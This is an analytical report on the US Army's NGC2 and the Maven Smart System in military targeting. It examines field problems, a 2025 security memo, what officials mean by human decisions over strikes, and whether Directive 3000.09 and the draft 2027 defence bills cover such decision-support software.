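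DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) is based on four days at the exercise and interviews with dozens of soldiers. The soldiers found the live tracking of friendly positions useful, but connections failed fairly often, some applications left out data they needed and equipment overheated. Some soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use the tablets, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). These problems are normal for a prototype, but they matter more in targeting than in most office work because an officer who can't open the image behind a target has to trust the label, wait or drop the target.

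According to GAO, the Army Test and Evaluation Command found after the Ivy Sting event in early 2026 that the communications links were resilient, though the event had not fully stressed them. The command left it to later tests to determine how the data layer copes with poor connections. On the last day of Capstone 6, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to expand, beginning with I Corps in Washington state. Its tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO found that the Army had neither a detailed schedule nor an estimate of the full cost. The 4th Infantry Division's equipment and software alone cost more than $1 billion.

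### Exchanging targets with MSS

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said TITAN and MSS "absolutely complement each other" (Defense Daily). Data can go both ways between them, so a TITAN crew can send up something it has found, and a corps can send down a target for a unit's missiles.

The connection between MSS and NGC2 is less well documented. Palantir supplies software for both, and Foundry is part of NGC2's data layer, which should make it easier to hand over a target without losing parts of the record. Exchanges between organisations with separate systems have historically been "shockingly difficult", according to Breaking Defense (2026), but at Ivy Sting 4 an Army howitzer fired on a target that the Marine Corps had supplied through its own data.

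Suppose a corps analyst confirms a rocket launcher in MSS and the corps sends the target to a division. The coordinates and label use almost no bandwidth, but the satellite image may be too large for a weak link. The division's officer would then see a confirmed launcher without the image needed to verify it independently. Nobody will check for civilians if the officer assumes the corps already has and the corps assumes the division will.

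In the other direction, MSS could receive two reports of the same vehicle if TITAN and a corps analyst both find it in the same satellite image. An officer might take the two reports for independent confirmation, as reviewers did before the Belgrade bombing. To prevent this, each report needs to include its original source, and the systems that pass the report on need to keep that information.

### What a soldier still approves

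*Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) describes a fire mission in the 4th Infantry Division. Every forward observer has a handheld device connected to the division's main system. When an observer reports a target, algorithms now identify the data type and post the report to the artillery's shared map and execution software. A fire support officer, who coordinates artillery for a commander, then looks at the targeting information and sends the mission to the guns, a step that still requires a person.

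Palantir's platform could leave a person with less to do. Company representatives told Rozouvan that parts of it can run automatically until an operator approves the target, and the software then connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved the target from a phone or tablet. The military required a human in the loop for one attack drone at Capstone 6, Anduril's Bolt-M, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

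In each case a person has to act before the weapon is used, but it is unclear from the accounts what that person has to look at before acting. A tablet in a moving vehicle has a smaller screen than a workstation and often a worse connection, and its user may be under fire.

### The September 2025 security memo

On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the Anduril-led prototype to operate, signed an internal memo on its security. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, adding that the Army could not verify that the software was secure. Photographs show the division firing at Ivy Sting 1 eleven days after Chiulli signed the memo. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) carries Reuters' account of the memo.

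Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or duties, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws, and three others each had more than 200 possible flaws still to be reviewed. Chiulli concluded that an enemy could probably gain lasting access without anyone noticing, and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". He also saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", as Pomerleau quotes him in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

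Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that the concerns had already been dealt with during normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army find and reduce security risks.

These replies are largely consistent with the memo. An early prototype usually has flaws, and an official who lists them bluntly is doing the job properly. Palantir's answer addresses only part of Chiulli's main complaint, which was about the system as a whole. Target Workbench can restrict what each user sees and log every change, but those functions don't control what the same user does in another developer's application.

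The Army has since tightened its security. Officials told Axios that every application now undergoes code scans and a risk assessment before soldiers use it. In recent testing, monitoring software detected one application behaving strangely and isolated it while staff investigated. At Ivy Mass, an Army team attacked the network to find weaknesses. These steps are good evidence that the Army is looking for bad software and intruders, but weaker evidence that it has fixed the problems with permissions and logs, which neither Anduril nor Garciga addressed in detail.

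Permissions and logs let investigators establish who approved a strike. Suppose a howitzer hits a farmhouse and investigators ask who sent the mission. If only three officers had permission to send it, the list of suspects is short. If anyone with a login could send it, the investigators may have to rely on people's memories. Without a log, they also can't tell whether the officer opened the image, someone moved the coordinates after the approval, or an intruder was using the account.

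Besides a name and a time, a useful log therefore has to record the location, label and image as they stood at approval, because the map will have changed by the time anyone investigates. It should also include the version of the model that made the detection, since engineers may replace it within weeks.

In the field, even the name in the log may be wrong. Ellis told reporters that an early version of the tablet software made soldiers type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves and in moving vehicles. Commanders had the companies change it so that a soldier logs in once and further security checks run in the background. The change was sensible, because soldiers who can't get into a system will find ways around it. But if a sergeant logs in and a lieutenant later picks up the tablet, the log may name the sergeant as the person who approved the lieutenant's mission. A hub that has lost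 its connection would also have to keep its log on board until it could send a copy elsewhere, so the enemy could destroy the only record of an approval by destroying the vehicle.

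## What officials mean when they say a human decides

A good log can show who approved a strike, but not how much that person decided. Officials nearly always say that humans make the decisions when the military uses MSS, but they mean several different things by this. Some of these claims would be true even if the person who approved a strike knew almost nothing about the target.

### Statements from commanders, NGA, CDAO and Palantir

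Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, made the most explicit promise in a video released on 11 March 2026, during the second week of the war against Iran. He said that humans would "always make final decisions" on what to shoot, what not to shoot and when. He added that AI tools, which he did not name, could turn processes that used to take hours or even days into seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026).

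Cooper's other well-known remark is vaguer. At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, he described meeting teams that used AI to sift through information and speed up decisions, and said that "humans are always in the loop in this process". In the transcript, Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), "this process" seems to mean the sifting and the decisions it supports. Someone who only reads a summary could count as being in that loop, so Cooper promised less in April than he did in March.

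Whitworth, NGA's director, spoke mostly about identification. In August 2024 he told reporters at the Defense Writers Group (2024) that the agency tries to be certain about "distinction", the legal duty to tell combatants from civilians, and that this is one of the hardest parts of targeting. That November, at the event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, he said that accountability was still "with a commander" and that MSS was an aid to decisions, "not a decision-maker". He didn't know whether targeting would become autonomous, but called that "certainly not an American way of war for offensive operations".

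Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, called positive identification the "prerogative" of the president, the defense secretary and the officers to whom they delegate the authority to attack. NGA supplies a finding and a level of confidence, and someone with that authority decides whether they are enough. Whitworth also cited the Army's vision of 1,000 decisions an hour in the speech.

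Cameron Stanley of CDAO told a House subcommittee on 14 May 2026 that the Pentagon had wanted a solution that "brought humans back into the loop", according to Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*. He was talking about analysts who spent 16 hours a day on drone footage and still could not keep up. His written testimony refers to tools that "amplify human judgment". Both phrases are about helping people understand what sensors recorded, and neither describes a person approving anything.

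Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, told the BBC in the spring of 2026 that there is "always a human that makes the ultimate decision". He added, "That's the current set-up," which does not promise that it will stay that way. In the same interview, republished by MyJoyOnline, he called MSS a "support tool". His colleague Shyam Sankar told Bloomberg TV that people would remember the Iran war as the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). Both descriptions can be true, but Palantir has a commercial reason to credit its software with the results and presumably a legal one to leave the decisions to its customers.

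Officers who used the software have described more specific tasks. O'Callaghan spoke of analysts checking what the computer had found, and the targeting officer in Bloomberg's article spoke of signing off on targets. Different people may do these two jobs.

President Trump told Time magazine in early April 2026 that he wouldn't let AI make lethal decisions, because that is "a decision that a president has to make" (Good Morning America, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, 2026). No president could personally approve 13,000 targets, so in practice "a president" has to mean the officers who act on the president's authority.

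### Five separate claims

| Claim | True if | False if |
|---|---|---|
| A person presses the last button. | No weapon fires without a human act. | Software can release a weapon by itself. |
| A person confirms each detection. | Someone compares it with the image or another source. | It goes forward on the model's label alone. |
| A commander sets the rules in advance. | The commander chose the criteria, and they fit the case. | Someone else chose them, or nobody foresaw the case. |
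| A commander answers for the result. | Investigators can identify the commander, and a careless approval has consequences. | Nobody can establish who approved it, or nothing happens to them. |
| The software only informs. | People can reject its output, and sometimes do. | They accept nearly everything, or never see the alternatives. |

Cooper's March promise covers much more than the final act of firing, because deciding what not to shoot requires some knowledge of the target. Mosley's "ultimate decision" might mean only that final act. In the example Palantir gave Rozouvan, the pilot only has to release the missile, and could be the person in the chain who knows least about what is on the ground.

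The claim that a person confirms each detection can't be literally true. Whitworth said in 2025 that NGA received millions of detections a day and used AI to help sift through them. At five seconds each, checking three million detections a day would take 174 analysts working around the clock. Checking them all would also have little point, since most detections never become targets. A more reasonable version of the claim is that a person confirms every detection nominated for attack. That is true only if the analyst opens the image before clicking "accept".

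Commanders set rules in advance, such as which kinds of target matter most, but these rules are poor evidence that anyone made a decision about a particular target, because a fully autonomous weapon could follow them too. Accountability is also poor evidence of such a decision, because a commander can be responsible for a strike that happened while they were asleep. Accountability helps protect civilians mainly when commanders expect to answer for mistakes and therefore check more carefully.

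The claim that software only informs has become harder to assess as the software has improved. Gregory Allen, who helped design the military's current AI policy, told ABC News that models can now almost write the first draft of an intelligence report and can recommend which aircraft or artillery should strike. An officer can reject a recommendation, so in that sense it is still information. CDAO's chief stated in a sworn declaration in June 2026 that a version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had contributed to MSS workflows during the Iran war. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), US forces used those workflows to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Grok's contribution could have been anything from tidying up reports to proposing targets.

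### Whitworth's "no human hands" remark

In early June 2025, Whitworth told a conference that "no human hands" took part in some of the intelligence that NGA was circulating. He was describing how the agency labels products made by AI. According to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*, it puts a border around them with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), so that commanders, the defense secretary and the president know to ask more questions. The remark did not cover target approvals or strikes, although out of context it could sound like an admission that machines were running part of the kill chain on their own.

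It is less clear how much of each product was automatic. Whitworth called the products "100 percent machine-generated", but he also said their label has a grid that shows whether a machine interpreted the image or distributed the result. A report that an analyst wrote and software sent out is very different from one in which a model also read the image. NGA would not release an example of the label.

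The remark counts against the claim that a person confirms each detection, because NGA can apparently send a commander a finding that no analyst has checked. The recipient, who is probably less expert than an analyst, then has to make the first human check. Whitworth seems to have recognised this risk, since he said in the same talk that in targeting a model may have to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check". The label is a good safeguard as long as it stays with the finding. If someone copies only the coordinates onto a target card in MSS, the officer who approves the target may assume an analyst has looked at the image.

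### Batches, unseen images and dropped candidates

Suppose a commander reads a list of 40 targets in ten minutes, or 15 seconds per target, and approves them all with one signature. The approval could still be sound if analysts and lawyers had spent days on each target and could remove any of them, because the commander would only have to decide whether this was the right list. But if the staff expected the commander to catch mistakes while the commander expected the staff to have caught them, perhaps nobody made a real decision about some of the targets.

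Even a well-prepared list will often contain an error. If each target on a list of 40 has an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is about 45 percent. A commander might reasonably approve a single target at 98 percent confidence without realising that a list of 40 such targets more likely than not includes a mistake.

A batch can also be a category, such as every rocket launcher found in a certain valley before dawn. The commander is approving attacks on launchers that nobody has found yet, so whoever identifies a particular truck as a launcher makes the decision about that truck. If software makes the identification and nobody reviews it, Cooper's promise is broken even though a commander signed the order.

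A commander who approves a strike without seeing the imagery isn't necessarily careless, because no commander could study the images behind thousands of targets and a trained analyst would understand them better. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Whitworth described a sensible division of labour in which the officer with authority to attack learns how confident the intelligence staff are. He also said in Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* that positive identification needs "layers" of evidence and some corroboration.

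The approval is therefore only as reliable as the account of the evidence the commander receives. If that account leaves out the doubts, as the Belgrade target package did, the commander approves the target's label without knowing that it may be wrong.

Software can also affect a decision by leaving things out. A detection model discards objects that score below its threshold, and a ranking can put a candidate so far down that nobody opens it. If a model drops a real launcher, no person has decided not to shoot it, which contradicts the literal meaning of Cooper's promise. The harm usually falls on American forces, because the surviving launcher may fire at them.

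Civilians can die if the software leaves out a reason not to attack, although leaving out a possible target may spare them. A model trained only on military vehicles won't flag a bus parked beside a launcher, and a summary may omit a report that families have moved into a targeted warehouse. When weapons are scarce, it also matters which targets the software selects. If it shows an officer ten of 200 launchers, the officer can review all ten carefully but still has no part in choosing them. A unit could find out how serious these omissions are by having analysts check a random sample of what the software dropped.

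### The case for the officials' description

MSS has no legal authority to order an attack, which gives officials a strong answer to the charge that a machine is choosing whom to kill. The president and the defense secretary delegate that authority to commanders, who may reject any recommendation and remain subject to military law if they approve an unlawful strike.

Long before Project Maven, intelligence staff nominated targets, lawyers advised on them and commanders approved them. MSS passes targets between people in the same roles. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, agrees that algorithms do not simply turn raw data into an approved target. Stanley's praise for MSS was about the clerical work of moving detections between systems, but Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* takes it to mean that people used to do too much of the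 "mental lifting".

Their best argument is that people with more information make better decisions. If a model spots someone near the target sooner than an analyst would, as with the shepherd in the drone video, the officer has a chance to stop. The corps's 2021 test also supports this argument. Mosley argues that commanders act faster because MSS has made them more efficient, and denies that it rushes them.

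The claim that the approval chain is unchanged is the weakest part of the case. An officer may hold the same authority as before, but will have less time for each target if many more arrive and nobody else helps. RUSI warns that when people and machines work at different speeds, the technology may start to drive the decisions. Units also configure their own approvals, so a chain could become shorter without any change in the law.

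### Review times, refusals and other missing facts

None of these officials has given a figure for how long a person spends reviewing a target. Stanley gave Congress other figures, including a fourfold rise in users and an eightfold rise in daily AI data consumption. He also said that MSS and a related data platform had cut "targeting timelines" from days to seconds, and that the time needed to "synchronize targeting" in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours.

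If the whole process still takes hours, the seconds probably refer to an automated step such as a search, and a person would have plenty of time to think. If the seconds include the approval, the person would have almost no time. Stanley's testimony doesn't make clear which is right. Cooper's March statement is ambiguous in the same way, because he promised both that humans would decide and that processes would take seconds, without explaining how the two fit together.

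The officials also haven't disclosed how often people refuse a target. A refusal rate would be useful but hard to interpret on its own. If commanders reject one target in a thousand, the staff may be preparing targets well, or the commanders may be approving whatever they receive. The corps could find out which in an exercise by including targets it knows to be false and counting how many the commanders catch.

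Other basic facts are missing, such as the rank of the people who approve targets, how many targets each person handles in a shift and whether they usually open the image. The Pentagon declined to tell the BBC who would be responsible if something went wrong, citing operational security. That is a fair reason to keep quiet about a current operation, but a much weaker one for withholding the average review time in an exercise, and it hardly applies to members of Congress who can receive classified briefings.

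Congress doesn't seem to have had good answers either. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that senior members did not know how the military was using AI against Iran, though Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, was confident that a human was in the loop. On 30 April, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that she had not heard him rule out letting AI make "final targeting determinations". Cooper had publicly ruled this out seven weeks earlier, so she presumably wanted Hegseth to make the commitment himself.

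In late May, Vice President JD Vance said that humans, not machines, must make decisions over life and death. About a week later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to define what the human must be able to do. Its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes that a person approve each target, and the group's announcement of the letter adds that this person needs "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

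"Enough time" is hard to define in law because a tank in the open needs less study than a truck beside a warehouse. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill with a more concrete test: commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years. Investigators could check the record of a strike for that source. The test would be weaker if an analyst's look at the same satellite image counted, since a decoy that fools the model may fool the analyst too.

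## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires and which systems it covers

Members of Congress who want a rule on human approval could start from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy since 2012 on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires the armed services to design these systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the directive is about weapons, and it probably doesn't cover MSS.

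### The text in force

President Trump ordered an update of the directive on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it. According to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the update was still pending on 24 July. No revised text appears to have come out by 5 December. The Pentagon could have finished one without announcing it, though it published both earlier versions. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the text to go by for now.

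Trump's memorandum doesn't mention human judgment. He asked for an update and a yearly review to ensure that the military adopts "AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum also requires AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it. Human oversight comes up only in a complaint that rival countries neglect it. Hegseth could satisfy all of this by keeping the 2023 standard word for word or by replacing it with one based on control and accountability. The replacement would be weaker, because a commander can be accountable for a strike without having looked at the target.

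The memorandum set the same 90-day deadline for a policy on AI in "national security systems", a legal category that covers most military and intelligence networks and so presumably MSS. A classified annex was also due by then. There could therefore be rules for targeting software that the public can't read.

Trump also rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. The rescinded documents probably included a rule barring agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes this rule as White House policy. Other policies may still forbid this use of AI, but the change shows how easily a president can withdraw a rule that Congress has not put into law.

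### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that an operator watches and can stop is still autonomous if it needs no further input to attack.

A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected, either one by one or as "specific target groups". The weapon may itself find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot, but the operator must keep control over which targets are selected.

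Selection means identifying a particular target, or a specific group of targets, "for engagement". A model that draws a box around a rocket launcher has not selected it in this sense, because nobody has yet marked the launcher for attack.

The first definition depends on what a weapon can do, and the second on what its users intend. Tan points out that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they can act autonomously, and that only policy keeps them in that category. New orders could therefore make such a weapon autonomous without any change to the machine.

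The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or contain the phrase "human in the loop". Most autonomous weapons need approval from two undersecretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the review, nor do some defensive systems, such as those that shoot down missiles in an attack too fast or too large for people to handle.

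### The words of the standard

In August 2018 the United States submitted a paper on the standard to UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. Earlier editions of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a short guide for members of Congress, quote the paper's main points.

According to the paper, "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every case. The right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of war, the situation and even between functions of the same weapon. This flexibility is reasonable, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile over open water, where few civilians are likely to be nearby, while a staff planning to bomb a building in a town may have days. But the standard "has lacked a clear definition", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) puts it. A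 flexible term can excuse almost any practice unless someone has to state which level they chose and why. Senior reviewers have to verify this for new autonomous weapons, but for semi-autonomous weapons the service that develops the weapon decides.

The directive doesn't define a scale of "levels." Depending on the circumstances, it can be appropriate for a person to choose each target, approve a particular group of targets, or switch on a defensive system and watch it work. The directive sets no minimum number of reviewers or minimum review time for any of these.

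The Congressional Research Service explains "judgment" as broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. This is different from manual control. A pilot who fires a homing missile can't steer it afterwards, but may have thought hard before firing. The Army targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" had complete control over whether each target went forward, but may have exercised very little judgment. Under the American standard, people can therefore give up control of the weapon after launch, but a click is not enough to show that somebody judged the target.

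The phrase "over the use of force" means that the required judgment is about whether to attack. Software can search a thousand images without a person judging each one, as long as a person judges whether to attack what it finds. A person can also make that judgment in advance, as when a commander decides to activate a weapon in a certain area for two hours. The longer the time between the judgment and the attack, the more likely it is that something has changed, such as a bus stopping beside the target.

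The directive requires the services to design weapons "to allow" people to exercise judgment, and a weapon can meet this requirement even if its operator never looks at the screen. The directive also requires anyone who authorises or operates one of these weapons to do so with "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, and the services must certify that operators have been trained in exercising judgment. But it does not require a record of what a person considered before a particular attack.

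Many governments and campaign groups prefer a standard of "meaningful human control", and DiNapoli argues that the Pentagon should adopt it. The phrase usually means that a person understands how the weapon will behave, knows enough about the target and its surroundings, and can intervene in time. It puts more weight on the individual attack than the American standard does, so a commander's general decision to activate a weapon is less likely to satisfy it. But "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", and countries at the UN talks have not agreed on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. Britain uses "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website. The choice of phrase probably matters less for MSS than for a drone that picks its own targets. Officials already say that a person approves every MSS target, so under each standard the question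 is what that person knows and has time to check.

### Whether MSS is a weapon system

There is a simple argument that the directive doesn't apply to MSS. The directive governs weapon systems and expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and MSS does not select or engage targets by itself.

The second premise is true of MSS as officials describe it, but it isn't enough to exclude MSS from the directive. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which don't select their own targets either. MSS does roughly what the directive allows such weapons to do, which is to identify possible targets, point them out and rank the selected ones. The argument works only if MSS is neither a weapon system nor part of one.

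The directive refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system". The dictionary defines it as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services, personnel and means of delivery needed for self-sufficiency. "Related equipment" is broad enough to include targeting software, but "needed for self-sufficiency" suggests the software is excluded, because a launcher crew can fire without it, using coordinates read out over the radio.

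The answer depends on how a unit uses the software:

| Arrangement | Who selects the target | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| MSS as a map, with orders passed separately | A person | Not a weapon system |
| MSS linked to a launcher, with a person approving each target | A person | Disputed; semi-autonomous if covered |
| MSS linked to a launcher, with target types approved in advance and a person confirming each match | The person who confirms | Disputed; semi-autonomous if covered |
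| The same, with nobody confirming | The software | Autonomous |

As a stand-alone map, MSS fits the exclusion well. An officer who sees a launcher on the screen and phones an artillery unit is using an information system, and so are the many people who use MSS for supplies or readiness reports. The map can be wrong and lead to a bad strike, but that doesn't make it a weapon any more than it would an intelligence report.

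The first premise is much weaker once MSS sends the order directly to a launcher. Suppose an armed drone carries a model that spots vehicles and points them out to its operator. The drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, and the directive covers the model as part of it. The same model does the same job if it runs on a server and points out vehicles to an officer, who clicks to send one to a rocket launcher as a target. Whether the directive applies should not depend on which machine the model runs on.

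The best argument for excluding MSS from the directive is that it serves many weapons and is not part of any of them. The launcher has its own fire-control computer and crew, and the service that developed it has presumably already reviewed it. If every system that passes on coordinates were part of the weapon, the directive would also cover chat programs and telephones. This is a good reason not to treat all of MSS as a weapon. It is a weaker reason to exclude the part that ranks targets, recommends a launcher and transmits the order, because that part does more than pass on coordinates.

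The directive is clearest about target types. It defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes general classes of targets and types such as one model of tank. A commander who approves attacks on every rocket launcher in a valley before dawn has therefore not selected any targets in the directive's sense. If the software then matches a truck to that description and a launcher fires at it without anyone confirming the match, the software and the launcher together act as an autonomous weapon. The second premise is false in that case, even though a commander signed the order.

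A list of 40 launchers that analysts have already found is different, because a commander who signs it has selected each of those launchers individually. The directive sets no minimum time for the commander to review them.

These distinctions limit how a unit may configure its approvals in the software. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes counts as autonomous, and converting an existing weapon into an autonomous one normally requires the senior review. Combatant commanders must also ensure that nobody modifies a weapon to operate outside its approval. A unit that removed the last human approval between MSS and a launcher would probably break the policy unless the arrangement had already passed senior review. Removing an earlier check, such as an analyst's second look at the image, would not change the weapon's category.

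Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that the new directive should define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands other weapons. They write that the decision to strike is increasingly made in that software, while people still read the directive as if it were about drones and missiles. They also want the United States to adopt autonomy faster.

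Their definition would close a gap for future systems but would change little for MSS today. If a person has to approve each target, the software can't engage without further intervention, so it falls outside both the old definition and the new one. Bondar and Mande also want the directive to cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which is much broader and might include MSS now. To cover MSS reliably, the Pentagon would have to say that software can be part of a semi-autonomous weapon, or write separate rules for decision support.

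### What coverage would change

Even if the directive covered MSS, the senior officials would not have to approve it, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review. The directive would mainly affect testing, training and the design of the screen.

The services would have to test the software in realistic conditions against an enemy who uses countermeasures, including decoys, and keep watching for changes that call for more tests. Such testing and monitoring would suit a system whose models have repeatedly done worse in new terrain. Relevant staff would have to be able to audit the data behind the system's output, and its screens would have to make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. In the March 2026 demonstration, a target card was still called "Computer Vision Detection" after someone had nominated it, which would be hard to defend under that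 last rule.

The services would also have to certify that operators had been trained to exercise judgment. In March 2026 Emelia Probasco said that there was no formal training for MSS. Lawyers, who already advise on individual strikes, would also have to review the purchase or modification of the system. The Pentagon may do some of these things already under other policies, and Feinberg promised rigorous testing in his March 2026 memo on MSS. Under the directive, outsiders could check the system against a published list of requirements.

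### Whether officials accept the standard anyway

Officials could apply the standard to MSS without deciding whether it is a weapon. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, apply to AI generally and call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Admiral Cooper's promise that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot is already stricter than the directive, which permits autonomous weapons.

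However, these commitments are weaker than coverage by the directive. Cooper spoke for one command, and his successor could change the practice. No official who has described the human's role in MSS has publicly said that the system must meet the directive's requirements for testing, training or interfaces. These officials seem to accept that a person should exercise judgment, but not that they must prove it in the way the directive sets out.

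The law of war applies whether or not MSS counts as a weapon. CNN reported in May 2026 that the law makes commanders responsible for decisions to use lethal force and for the consequences, but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in the kill chain. The law holds a commander who approves an unlawful strike responsible afterward, while the directive's tests and training are supposed to prevent the mistake.

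Some members of Congress are trying to extend the directive to software like MSS, so they evidently think the current version doesn't cover it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called the extension a "big change". He said the Pentagon had used a lot of AI decision support to plan strikes in the Iran war, and that the proposal would require "some kind of governance around those too". The proposal and Clark's comments are good evidence of how people who work on the subject read the policy, though they aren't a legal ruling.

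### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put the standard into its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft requires the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association. This is stronger than the directive, under which it is enough for a system's design to allow such judgment.

The draft also requires that human operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and fall back on manual control. The system must give them enough data to monitor it and keep records of the data and logic it uses to select targets. The department would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. Its operational testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

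The draft bars lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" and bans the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). But the draft also makes it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. This mixture may explain why the committee's Republican majority accepted the provisions, which come largely from Democrats.

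An amendment to the defense bill by Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, would require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that his provision would effectively override Trump's memorandum by keeping people in the kill chain. That overstates the conflict, since Trump did not order anyone to remove them. But a law would prevent a new directive from dropping the standard.

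The Senate draft is much less certain to cover decision support. The draft largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill would require reviews of any "autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability" before development and again before fielding. Before development, reviewers would have to verify that "commanders, operators, and analysts" can exercise appropriate judgment. The directive mentions only commanders and operators, so adding analysts suggests that the senators had software like MSS in mind.

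But the Coons-Reed bill also copies the directive's exemption for systems "that are not weapon systems". The exemption appears in a list of kinds of autonomous weapon, where it makes little sense. The Pentagon's lawyers could argue that it exempts MSS from the whole bill. Others could answer that the list limits only the rules on weapons, not those on AI capabilities. Either way, the bill's ban on lethal force without human judgment applies only to autonomous weapons.

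The Coons-Reed bill also tries to define "levels". Weapons are Level 1 if their failure would pose little or no risk to life, and Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. Oddly, these are levels of danger, and the bill doesn't specify what a person must do at either one. An AI capability is Level 2 if it uses protected personal data, or if its failure would severely affect the department's ability to carry out the software's mission. MSS would probably qualify on the second ground. The bill lists harm to civilians among its reasons for having the categories, but doesn't make it a separate test for software.

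Kelly's Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would require the testing office to publish benchmarks that include "human-machine team performance". The public has no such measure for MSS. But the requirement applies to AI components in autonomous weapons, so it would apply to MSS only if MSS counted as part of such a weapon.

The House Armed Services Committee's version is clearer about scope. JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reports that Section 1513 would require the Pentagon to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the subcommittee that proposed the section listed planning, target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendations.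 MSS does most of these. But the House committee would leave the content of the rules to the Pentagon, which could meet the requirement with a few general sentences.

Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, told the magazine that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". He worried that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improved. That is a fair objection to fixed limits on what software may do, but it applies less to requirements to keep records or test accuracy, which would still be useful with better models.

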